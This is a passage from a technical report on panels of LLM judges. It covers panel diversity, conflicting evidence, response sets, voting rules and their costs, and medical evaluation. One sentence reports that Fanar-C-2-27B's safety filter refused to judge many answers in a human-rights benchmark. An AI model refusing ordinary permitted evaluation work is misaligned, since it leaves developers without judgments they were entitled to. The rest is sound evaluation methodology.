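Choosing which judges to include helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges, tried every way of replacing one or two of them, and kept the most diverse panel that was also more accurate than the original. They found such a panel in all eight cases (four datasets and two panel sizes). Diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels also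 came closer to how people divided, as the last row of the table shows for panels of five. On MNLI and toxicity, five judges chosen this way did slightly better than all 32.

That search selected for diversity, which doesn't guarantee a better match with people. Judges can err in many directions and still be far from how people divide, and in a few tests, adding a single judge improved one measure but worsened the other. Li and colleagues also chose and scored the panels on the same items, which makes the results look better than they would on new items. A developer repeating the exercise needs many human labels per item. When Li and colleagues cut the labels from 100 per item to five, their estimates of the panel's diversity fell by between a fifth and a third.

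### When the evidence conflicts

Sometimes the evidence itself is divided. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The supplied evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC labels such cases "conflicting".

Xu gave three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) 150 conflicting claims and 100 one-sided ones, along with the evidence. At first the judges could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Xu then added "conflicting" as a fourth answer.

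| | Took one side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone, three answers | 84.0% | 84% |
| Majority of three, three answers | 88.7% | 95% |
| Majority of three, four answers | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |

Voting among three answers helped on the one-sided claims but did slightly worse on the conflicting ones, where the majority took a side 4.7 points more often than Haiku did alone (95% interval 1.3 to 8.0). All three judges took a side in about 71% of the conflicting cases, so a shared tendency to take sides explains more of this than dissenters being outvoted. The effect did not appear in a second dataset, which Xu built by joining sentences that contradict each other, so voting does not always make taking a side more likely.

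The fourth answer made far more difference than the number of judges, but it also lowered accuracy on the one-sided claims by 17 points, because some judges now called clear evidence conflicting. Of the 27 remaining errors for which Xu had all three votes, the judges were unanimous in 14. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted. Confidence scores would not have helped with the face-mask claim, which the panel called "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

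Instructions also mattered a great deal. Xu's prompt defined "conflicting" in detail, told the judges not to reduce a mixed case to one side and included three worked examples. With that prompt, four newer models working alone took a side on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. With a prompt that only listed the four answers and briefly explained each, they took a side on 59% to 64%. The detailed prompt also produced fewer false "conflicting" verdicts, so it wasn't simply pushing the judges towards that answer.

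Two of those models often detected the conflict but still took a side. Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with a quotation for each side, on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. A separate question about the evidence may therefore reveal conflicts that a request for a verdict misses.

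All these rates depend on the benchmark's labels, which are open to dispute. When two reviewers independently checked 20 claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different ones. Some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings of the evidence.

### Checking a judge when several ratings are defensible

The usual check compares a judge's label with the one most people chose. On contested items, this can favor the wrong judge even if the people labeled carefully.

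Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, trace the problem to forced choice. A reader who thinks that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable still has to pick one. Suppose 60 of 100 readers pick "toxic". Those 60 may firmly believe the text is toxic and the other 40 may firmly believe it isn't, in which case 60 readers find the label reasonable. Or 30 may be sure it is toxic, 10 may be sure it isn't, and the other 60 may accept either answer and split evenly, in which case 90 find the label reasonable. The forced choices are identical in both cases, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would want to tell them apart.

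Judges and people may also pick different answers when unsure. A judge that picks "toxic" when unsure will seem to disagree with readers who pick "not toxic", even though both would accept the same answers. Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable (a "response set") and comparing judges with people on those sets.

Guerdan and colleagues ranked eight models in their toxicity example. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions to allow or block content were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, they report that the standard method can select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

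This evidence has an important gap, because Guerdan and colleagues didn't have people's response sets for these tasks. They inferred these sets from forced choices, under a range of assumptions about how often someone who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The reversals show that the choice of method can matter a lot, but a developer can't assume that Mistral Small is the better judge of toxicity.

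They first recommend adding a "maybe" answer and telling raters exactly when to use it, which takes little effort. Where that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small subset of items. In their tests, about 100 such pairs worked almost as well as response sets for every item.

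A judge also needs a fair human comparison. He and colleagues held out each rater in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. Across three sets of ratings of code and commit messages, the best judge from each original study scored below this human baseline overall. Some judges had seemed to beat people on the contested items, partly because a median is smoother than any one person's ratings. The selection of items also contributed, since an item counts as contested because those particular raters disagreed, and almost any outsider compares well with them. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage on contested code summaries. Three newer models and two methods that combine several LLM agents brought no consistent improvement.

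An LLM judge that passes a test against a group of people may only be agreeing with the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators, simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. An LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. When people hardly agreed at all, even random answers could pass, so the paper recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

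### Panels for emotional advice

The best-known attempt to handle subjectivity with a very large panel is *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), in which 20 models wrote 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts, answered them all and judged one another's answers. One dilemma was based on a scenario in which Sarah learns that someone is bullying her younger brother, who has begged her not to tell their parents. For comparison, 102 people gave 1,343 ratings of answers from nine of the models.

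People agreed with one another only 51.9% of the time and with the council's majority 54.2%. The council's ranking of the nine models matched the human ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.92, because individual differences of opinion largely cancel out over many dilemmas. But one member, DBRX, did about as well alone.

The council's clearest advantage was in telling models apart. Zhao and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose confidence intervals didn't overlap. The average judge separated 53.3% of pairs and the council 90.5%. The 90.5% figure comes from treating all 20 judges' verdicts as separate observations, which probably makes the intervals too narrow if the judges share mistakes. When the council cast one majority vote per comparison, it separated 73.7% of pairs, the same as Mistral Large alone.

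In simulations, adding judges or dilemmas helped much less beyond about nine judges and 50 dilemmas. With fewer than 20 to 30 dilemmas, adding dilemmas was better than adding judges. Zhao and colleagues say that matching the spread of human opinion was secondary to getting the final ranking right. Their study supports using a panel to rank models on emotional advice, but not using the panel's votes to estimate how many people would like a particular answer.

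### Alternatives to more judges

A tighter rubric is often the cheapest alternative. "Is this comment toxic?" can become "Does it insult or threaten a person or group?", with a rule for quotations and another for doubtful cases. Xu's results suggest that such detail can change verdicts more than extra votes do. But whoever writes the rubric also decides part of the dispute. If they rule that sarcasm doesn't count as an insult, the judges may agree perfectly while many readers remain offended, so the writer needs the authority to make that rule.

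hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot. Several annotators may be necessary when a company works across different fields or cultures. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as part of what an evaluation should capture, and cites earlier work on how majority voting can erase it. A single expert can decide what tone a company's own assistant should take, but one expert's view of toxicity does not represent the public's views well.

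Once someone is responsible for setting the standard, a developer can fit one judge to it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgeProfile* why, on matters of taste, this may work better than a vote. They asked 21 judges to choose between pairs of answers and to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. On one pair of workout plans, 19 judges split eight to eleven over which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and the 18 who gave a consistent answer on insight all found it more insightful. The judges agreed on these differences but weighed them differently, so adding another judge wouldn't have told the developer whether insight matters more than detail.

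This pattern was common. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that held up when the order was reversed. Agreement was much lower on some of the more factual attributes, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer. Some apparent differences of taste are therefore disagreements about whether an answer is right.

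Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from labelled examples. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a test on four judges, 256 labels from each data source raised agreement by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, but with 32 labels two of the four got slightly worse. The full method takes 174 calls per pair because it compares 87 attributes in both orders. A version with six attributes takes 12 calls, and it beat a written rubric with the same six attributes on three of the four judges and practically tied on the other.

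A developer who wants to learn how people's opinions divide can ask people instead of LLM judges. By Li and colleagues' measure, two randomly chosen readers per comment would describe the division over toxicity better than 32 judges did, and four would do so on each language-inference task. The readers have to come from the population the developer cares about. Paying them to read every output would usually be too expensive, but a sample is enough to estimate how often opinion is divided and on what kinds of output. Relying on LLM judges alone also risks hiding real differences of view on contested tasks such as hate speech, because the judges tend to agree with one another more than people do (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

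### When to report a split

A team should report how a panel split when people could reasonably disagree and whoever uses the result can act on the split. A product manager choosing between two writing styles learns more from "eight judges preferred the first for its insight, and eleven preferred the second for its detail" than from "the second won". A filter that must either show or hide a comment needs a single verdict, but the team can still record the votes and review comments with close votes.

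Before reporting a split, the team should find out what caused it. If a judge changes its answer when the order of two outputs changes, its vote is mostly noise. If the judges disagree about a fact, the team should check it. Asking about a few attributes separately, as Cao and colleagues did, helps distinguish these cases from a real difference in priorities. The judges also need an answer option for uncertain cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain on the questions that divided the human annotators. Xu's judges used their "conflicting" answer too rarely, so a team can't assume that such an option will work.

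A team shouldn't present vote counts as shares of the public, because six "toxic" votes out of nine don't mean that 67% of readers would agree. To estimate how many would, the team can take comments that several people have labelled, select those that the panel voted toxic by six to three, and calculate the share of human labels that were "toxic". Unanimous verdicts need the same check. If readers split 60 to 40 on comments that all nine judges call toxic, the team should report that split.

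## Choosing a voting rule when missed failures are costly

A filter must either send an output or stop it, so a developer who uses several judges has to decide in advance how many fail votes stop an output. The any-flag rule requires one fail vote, the majority rule requires fail votes from more than half of the judges, and the unanimous-fail rule requires them from all of the judges. Any-flag misses the fewest failures but raises the most false alarms, and unanimous-fail does the opposite. The right choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common failures are.

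### The cost of each rule

Let $b$ be the share of outputs that are bad, $m$ the share of bad outputs that the rule misses, and $f$ the share of good outputs that it flags. The expected cost of mistakes is then

$$\text{cost per output} = b\,m\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-b)\,f\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

The formula assumes that correct flags cost nothing. A team that pays someone to review every flag should subtract the price of one review from $C_{\text{miss}}$, because it doesn't pay to review a failure that was never flagged.

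Suppose that 5% of a customer-service assistant's replies are bad, and that each of three judges detects 60% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If the judges err independently, any-flag misses a bad reply only when all three miss it, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. All three pass 0.95³ = 85.7% of good replies, so any-flag raises a false alarm on the other 14.3%. The last column of the table assumes that a missed failure costs $20 and a false alarm costs $2.

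| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Missed failures per 1,000 replies | False alarms per 1,000 replies | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 5% | 20.0 | 47.5 | $495 |
| Any-flag | 93.6% | 14.3% | 3.2 | 135.5 | $335 |
| Majority | 64.8% | 0.7% | 17.6 | 6.9 | $366 |
| Unanimous-fail | 21.6% | 0.01% | 39.2 | 0.1 | $784 |

The best rule depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Any-flag beats one judge once a miss is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm. But majority makes fewer of both kinds of mistake than one judge here, so a developer who is already paying for three judges should compare any-flag with majority. Any-flag beats majority once a miss is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Unanimous-fail is the best rule only if a miss is less than about a third as bad as a false alarm.

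These ratios rise quickly as failures become rarer, because there are more good outputs to flag by mistake and fewer bad ones to catch. If 1% of replies were bad instead of 5%, any-flag would beat one judge only above a ratio of about 27 and majority only above about 47.

### Failures that no judge can see

Shared mistakes weaken the case for any-flag. Suppose that 20% of the bad replies are invisible to every judge, perhaps because they cite a refund policy that sounds right but doesn't exist. To keep each judge's overall detection rate at 60%, let each one detect 75% of the remaining failures, again independently. Any-flag now detects

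$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.25^3) = 78.8\%$$

of failures instead of 93.6%. It has to beat a ratio of about 9.4, not 5.2, to be better than one judge. Majority actually improves slightly, to 67.5%, because the judges now agree more often on the failures that they can see. The break-even ratio between any-flag and majority rises from 8.9 to about 23.

At the prices in the example, this changes the best choice from any-flag to majority. Any-flag now costs $483 per 1,000 replies, only slightly less than the $495 for one judge, while majority costs $339. A developer who assumed independence would choose any-flag and pay 43% more for mistakes than necessary. The example still treats false alarms as independent. If judges tend to flag the same good outputs, any-flag raises fewer false alarms than the table shows, which partly offsets the failures it misses.

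### Fourteen lenient judges

Real judges can be much worse at finding failures than those in the example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all of it. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found that about 7.6% of it was bad, either because the advice was wrong or because it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

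Jain and colleagues count valid feedback as "positive", so their "true positive rate" is the share of valid feedback that a judge passes, and their "true negative rate" is the detection rate, the share of invalid feedback that it fails. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but detected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the most, 53.5%, but also failed 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

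Majority voting is a poor rule for judges like these, because they are usually wrong about bad outputs. In Jain and colleagues' data, a majority vote of 14 judges detected 19.2% of the bad feedback. They proposed a "minority veto", which fails an item if at least four judges fail it. The veto detected 30.9% of the bad feedback and wrongly failed 4.5% of the good feedback.

Lowering the threshold to a single vote (any-flag) would have caught more failures, but about 74% at most, because between 26% and 29% of the bad feedback in the study got past all 14 judges. Fourteen independent judges that each detected 25% of failures would together catch 98%. Any-flag would also have raised many false alarms. Only 58% of the good feedback passed all 14 judges, and for the other 42% at least one judge voted to fail it or gave no usable verdict.

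The veto did much better at estimating a system's average quality. Across the six labelled systems, its estimate of the share of good feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The veto misses most of the bad feedback, but it also flags some good feedback, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in the average. Of 1,000 items, about 76 are bad. The veto flags roughly 23 of those and 42 good ones, or 65 in all, so it estimates that 93.5% of the feedback is good when the true figure is 92.4%. That might be accurate enough for a developer choosing between two feedback systems, but if a teacher relied on the veto to stop wrong advice, 69% of it would still reach students, and almost two thirds of the items the veto stopped would be good.

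The choice of rule also determines what happens when a judge's reply is unreadable. About 9.7% of the verdicts in this study were missing at first, mostly because a judge had changed the feedback's wording or line number when copying it. The majority rule needed eight votes to pass an item, so every missing vote counted against the item, and the rule's largest error was 14.8 points. That error fell to 4.8 points after Jain and colleagues recovered most of the missing verdicts. The veto counts only votes to fail, so missing verdicts hardly affected it. But this means it treats a missing verdict as a pass, which is the riskier default for a filter that guards against serious failures.

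### Correcting the average

A developer who only needs a system's average quality can correct for the judges' errors instead of looking for a better voting rule. Jain and colleagues assumed that judge $j$ has the same miss rate $m_j$ and false-alarm rate $f_j$ for every system. If a share $g_i$ of system $i$'s outputs is good, the judge should then pass this share of them:

$$P_{ij} = g_i\,(1 - f_j) + (1 - g_i)\,m_j$$

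With 14 systems and 14 judges, we have 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknown quantities. Jain and colleagues searched for the values of the unknowns that best fit the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the experts' labels. Without labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points because the fit reproduced the judges' leniency. With labels for one system, the method was about as accurate as the veto. With labels for five, its error on the remaining system averaged 1.2 points.

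Jain and colleagues describe this result as twice as good as the veto's, which slightly overstates the difference. The regression's 1.2 is the average of six errors, each from testing on the one system left out of calibration, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The veto's threshold of four also came from the labelled data. Still, with labels for at least four systems, even the regression's worst result beat the best voting rule. Most of the effort goes into labelling, which took about 200 hours for the feedback from five systems.

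With one judge, the correction is a single formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it in terms of the share of good outputs, but it is easier to read in terms of failures:

$$\text{share bad} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d - f}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate. Suppose a judge detects 25% of failures, wrongly flags 4% of good outputs and flags 5.6% of outputs overall. The formula estimates that 7.6% are bad. If the false-alarm rate were really 3%, the answer would be 11.8%. A one-point error in $f$ moves the estimate by four points because the denominator is so small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable in just this situation.

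The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about 20% of the failures of agents carrying out transactions for customers. The judge reported no failures in one batch. According to the paper, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people also check some of the outputs.

None of these corrections identifies which outputs are bad, so a team that wants to stop individual failures still needs better judges or a lower threshold.

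### Accepting only what every judge accepts

Code that runs without an error message can still return the wrong numbers, and nobody may notice for months. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, therefore tested a strict rule that accepts a database query written by a language model only if every judge calls it correct. They call this rule "unanimous", but it is any-flag in this report's terms because a single fail vote rejects the query. Their "false positive rate" is the share of wrong queries that the rule accepts, or missed failures.

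The judges were the six best of 15 open models at writing queries for an online shop's database. Each model answered 82 requests, and all six judged the resulting 492 queries, including their own. To find out which queries were correct, Ullah and Serwadda ran each one on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query. They then evaluated every possible panel of one to six judges.

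- With one judge, the results varied widely. Some judges accepted nearly all the good queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.
- The best panels of two or three still accepted nearly all the good queries, and missed failures fell below about 60%.
- With four or five judges, missed failures became low for most panels, but the panels also accepted fewer good queries. The only panel of six continued the trend.

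Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small panel of strong models over a single judge, but the best pair or trio performed only slightly better than the best single judge. The missed-failure rates are also uncertain because the study had few wrong queries to detect. Five of the six models answered almost all requests correctly, and many of the wrong queries probably came from the sixth.

They ranked the panels by Youden's $J$, a common measure equal to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Maximizing $J$ minimizes the expected cost only when $b\,C_{\text{miss}} = (1-b)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$, where $b$ is the fraction of queries that are wrong. If 5% of queries are wrong, a miss must cost 19 times as much as a false alarm for this to hold. A team with a different cost ratio could prefer a different panel from the same data.

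Any-flag also works with repeated runs of one model, at least for finding errors in mathematical proofs. Suppose a model detects a subtle error in 30% of its runs. With seven independent runs, a majority would flag the proof only 13% of the time, but at least one would flag it 92% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that, in practice, adding runs hardly changed the results of majority voting but kept improving those of any-flag.

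Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as one check finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, it raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Part of the gain in detection comes from reading smaller pieces closely rather than from the voting rule.

Some of those apparent false alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had rated good but GPT-5-mini had rejected. Of these, 10 contained a serious error that the graders had missed, 6 had a minor error, and 4 had been rejected for nonsensical reasons. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense. Any-flag rejects an output if even one judge flags it, so a single judge that often invents errors can make the whole panel reject good outputs.

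More checks can only move the rule in one direction. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which also rejects a proof if any run finds an error, points out that each extra run may add a flag but can't remove one. Missed failures therefore fall and false alarms rise with every run. (That paper counts a proof with an error as "positive", so its "false positives" are false alarms, whereas in *Vibe Coding on Trial* they are missed failures.)

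### When the good outputs are the rare ones

If a model generates hundreds of attempted proofs of an open problem, nearly all will be wrong, and throwing away the one correct proof may be the worst mistake. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit, such as 5%, on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of valid solutions wrongly rejected. It then looks for the rule that detects the most bad solutions within that limit. The paper counts a valid solution as "positive", so it writes the false-alarm rate as FNR and the detection rate as TNR.

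Experts then read everything that the judge passes. For each good solution that survives, the number they have to read is

$$1 + \frac{b\,m}{(1-b)(1-f)}$$

If 5% of solutions are good, experts without a judge would read an average of 20 solutions to find each good one. A judge that detects 36% of the bad solutions with a 5% false-alarm rate reduces this to 13.8, and one that detects 58% at the same false-alarm rate reduces it to 9.4.

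Nie and colleagues compared voting rules on 16 runs of gpt-oss-120b. They chose this open model because it was too weak to solve many of the problems itself. The table shows the detection rate under a 5% limit on false alarms. The test sets Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. When a rule exceeded the limit, they treated it as passing everything, which gives a detection rate of zero.

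| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Any-flag | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Unanimous-fail | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Best number of fail votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Separate check of each error | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

Any-flag almost always exceeded the limit, because the model flagged too many correct proofs at least once in 16 runs. But with GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, it stayed within the limit and detected 82.9% of the bad solutions, as many as any other number of votes did. Unanimous-fail always stayed within the limit but missed most of the bad solutions. A threshold between the two did better than either in every test with gpt-oss-120b.

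Adding more votes soon stopped improving detection. On Putnam100, the detection rate was 41.4% with 16 runs and 39.7% with 64. On FirstProof-Eval, it was 35.6% with either number. Extra runs give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but if it rejects some good solutions more often than some bad ones, no threshold on the rejection rate can separate all the good solutions from the bad.

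The last row of the table shows the method that Nie and colleagues propose. One prompt searches the whole solution and then smaller parts of it for possible errors. A separate prompt examines each proposed error 16 times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The method rejects the solution if any error gets enough votes. In effect, it applies any-flag only to errors that have passed a vote, so a careless objection doesn't get a good proof rejected. It also beat plain voting when both used the same number of tokens, so the advantage came from asking a narrower question.

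The detection rates for the vote thresholds are optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose and tested each threshold on the same solutions. These sets contain only 35 to 50 good solutions, so a 5% limit allows one or two false alarms. When they instead set the threshold using 100 other good solutions, plain voting could keep false alarms under 5% with reasonable confidence only by passing every solution. With a 10% limit, it detected 29.3% of failures on Putnam100, compared with 45.5% when they chose the threshold on the test set. The separate error check held up far better, detecting 77.6% with the 5% limit and 81.0% with the 10% limit.

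### Too many alarms to read

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, had the opposite problem to Jain and colleagues. Its judges flagged far too much. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) that the judges failed 140,000 outputs over six months, and that a second model disagreed with 94% of those verdicts. When a provider upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, its pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff spent time establishing that the product itself hadn't changed.

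These judges' flags go to analysts, who look for problems in the product to fix. The judges don't block anything, and a separate system moderates conversations as they happen. An analyst can read only so many flags, so a false alarm may keep them from seeing a real failure.

Suppose 100,000 outputs a day contain 100 failures, and analysts can read 100 flagged outputs a day. One judge from the earlier example would flag about 5,055 outputs, of which 60 are real failures, so analysts who read 100 of them at random would find about one failure. Three independent judges under unanimous-fail would flag about 34 outputs, of which 22 are real failures. The analysts could read all 34 and find about 20 times as many failures as with one judge, even though the stricter rule detects far fewer failures overall.

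MagicSchool switched to a unanimous-fail rule, using repeated runs of one judge rather than a panel of different models. It has 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. Each judge runs up to five times on a case, and the case goes to the main queue only if every run fails it. Cases with a split verdict go to a lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues also changed the model behind some of the judges and rewrote most of the rubrics, for example by telling a judge to pass anything that is a matter of opinion.

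| On 2,482 synthetic test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the voting rule. Their results suggest that the other two changes mattered a great deal. Five of the 21 judges still run only once, so voting doesn't affect them. One of these checks whether the language suits the student's grade. With a new model and a simpler rubric, it went from flagging 11.28% of the cases to flagging none. Unanimous-fail also can't explain the rise in real failures from 24 to 43, because it only removes flags. The rise probably came from the new rubrics and models, some of which were stricter about particular failures, though the team also checked the two sets of flags in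 different ways.

To check that the new set-up still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 synthetic cases, each with an obvious violation. The final judges flagged all of them, whereas before the changes some judges had missed up to 27% of theirs. This is reassuring about blatant failures but is weak evidence about subtler ones. Some judges were tested on as few as 12 of the synthetic cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so the share of correct flags may be lower on real traffic.

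Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule would not be appropriate for front-line moderation. A miss would do far more harm if a message about self-harm could reach a student, and under their rule one lenient run would let the message through.

### Setting the threshold from labelled outputs

A developer doesn't have to assume that judges are independent to choose a voting rule. With some labelled outputs, it is enough to count how often an output with a given number of fail votes is really bad. If a miss costs $R$ times as much as a false alarm, the rule should stop an output whenever its chance of being bad is greater than

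$$\frac{1}{1+R}$$

With three judges, any-flag and majority treat an output differently only if it gets exactly one fail vote. In the first example, 10.1% of those outputs are bad. At a cost ratio of 10 the cutoff is 9.1%, so the developer should stop them by using any-flag. If all three judges miss the same 20% of failures, only 4.2% of the outputs with one fail vote are bad, and majority is the better rule. A developer can tell which case applies by labelling 100 or 200 outputs that got one fail vote, which is much more efficient than labelling outputs at random. The developer also needs to label a sample of outputs that no judge flagged, because this is the only way to find failures that all the judges miss.

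Moving the threshold can correct only some of a panel's mistakes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges assessed 3,241 pieces of code. The majority was wrong on 38% of the votes that split four to three and 14% of the rest. But 370 of its 569 errors came on votes that weren't close, and changing one vote would not have corrected them. Running a fifth of each program's tests gave the right answer 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the judges' majority. This comparison somewhat favours the tests, because each program's full set of tests determined the right answer.

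The same kind of count can show whether another judge is worth adding. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found that pairing two judges didn't work, because most of their disagreements were mistakes by the weaker one. The study suggests first checking that the new judge agrees with people clearly better than chance, then checking which judge was right when it disagreed with the existing ones. If one judge was right 142 times and the other 12, adding the weaker one will do harm. A split of 12 to 7 suggests that the cases are hard and a second opinion may help.

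Under the any-flag rule, the developer should look only at the outputs that the new judge flags and the others pass. If 3 of those are bad and 12 are good, the new judge is worth adding only when a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, before counting the price of the extra calls. A judge that is wrong in most of its disagreements with the others could still be worth adding if misses are harmful enough.

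Sometimes the developer can get the right balance by switching to a different single judge. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges the same instructions for deciding whether answers to ethical questions respected human rights. The rates below come from the paper's counts of verdicts that matched or contradicted the experts' labels.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
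|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% | 6.8% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 25.7% | 0.9% |

Raad and colleagues didn't test any voting rule, but the table puts limits on how well some would perform. Any-flag would raise false alarms on at least 11.2% of good answers, because GPT-4o-mini alone does. Unanimous-fail would detect at most about a quarter of the bad answers that Fanar agreed to judge (its safety filter refused many of the others). If 5% of answers were bad and a miss did more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm, using GPT-4o-mini alone would do less harm overall than using Grok alone. Either would need only one call per answer.

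## Medicine, law and finance: does a panel make high-stakes evaluation safer?

A missed failure can do far more harm in medicine, law or finance than in online shopping. The cost formula for voting rules therefore favors flagging more outputs, for example by adding judges under the any-flag rule. But another judge helps only if it can recognize the failure. Suppose an AI system writes a discharge summary that leaves out a patient's switch from one blood thinner to another. If a doctor has told the judges to check for the switch, almost any capable model can detect the omission. If the judges are told only to decide whether the summary is safe, they have to recognize on their own that the switch matters, and if none of them can, even a panel of ten will pass the summary.

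A panel therefore has to outperform its best member to justify its cost. It also needs to be compared with a competent human expert on the same task.

### Expert agreement as a yardstick

Experts disagree, and how much depends on how you measure it. Suppose each doctor gives the right verdict 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. But one doctor agrees with the majority of nine others about 85% of the time, because that majority is almost always right. A judge that matched the majority 80% of the time would look better than a doctor if compared with the 74.5% figure, but worse if compared with the 85% figure.

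The two measures differ in real data too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer as a guide. The average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between one physician and the consensus of the other nine. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. The fair comparison is with 0.709, so the judge did about as well as a typical physician. Comparing its score with 0.612 would make it look superhuman.

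A judge that matches physicians on average can still be unsafe. Kappa doesn't reflect that a missed failure may do more harm than a false alarm, and it leaves out cases where an expert abstains. Philipp and colleagues let physicians and judges abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained. A panel of such judges could be unanimous on a question that a careful doctor would refer to a specialist.

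### Checking whether a fact is present

The most favourable medical result for a panel comes from a narrow task. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked senior physicians to choose three facts that each patient's discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten models then judged whether an AI-written summary included each fact, and the majority vote became the panel's verdict. The test covered 30 patients at Stanford and summaries from two AI systems. Seven physicians checked the same summaries, and the study treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

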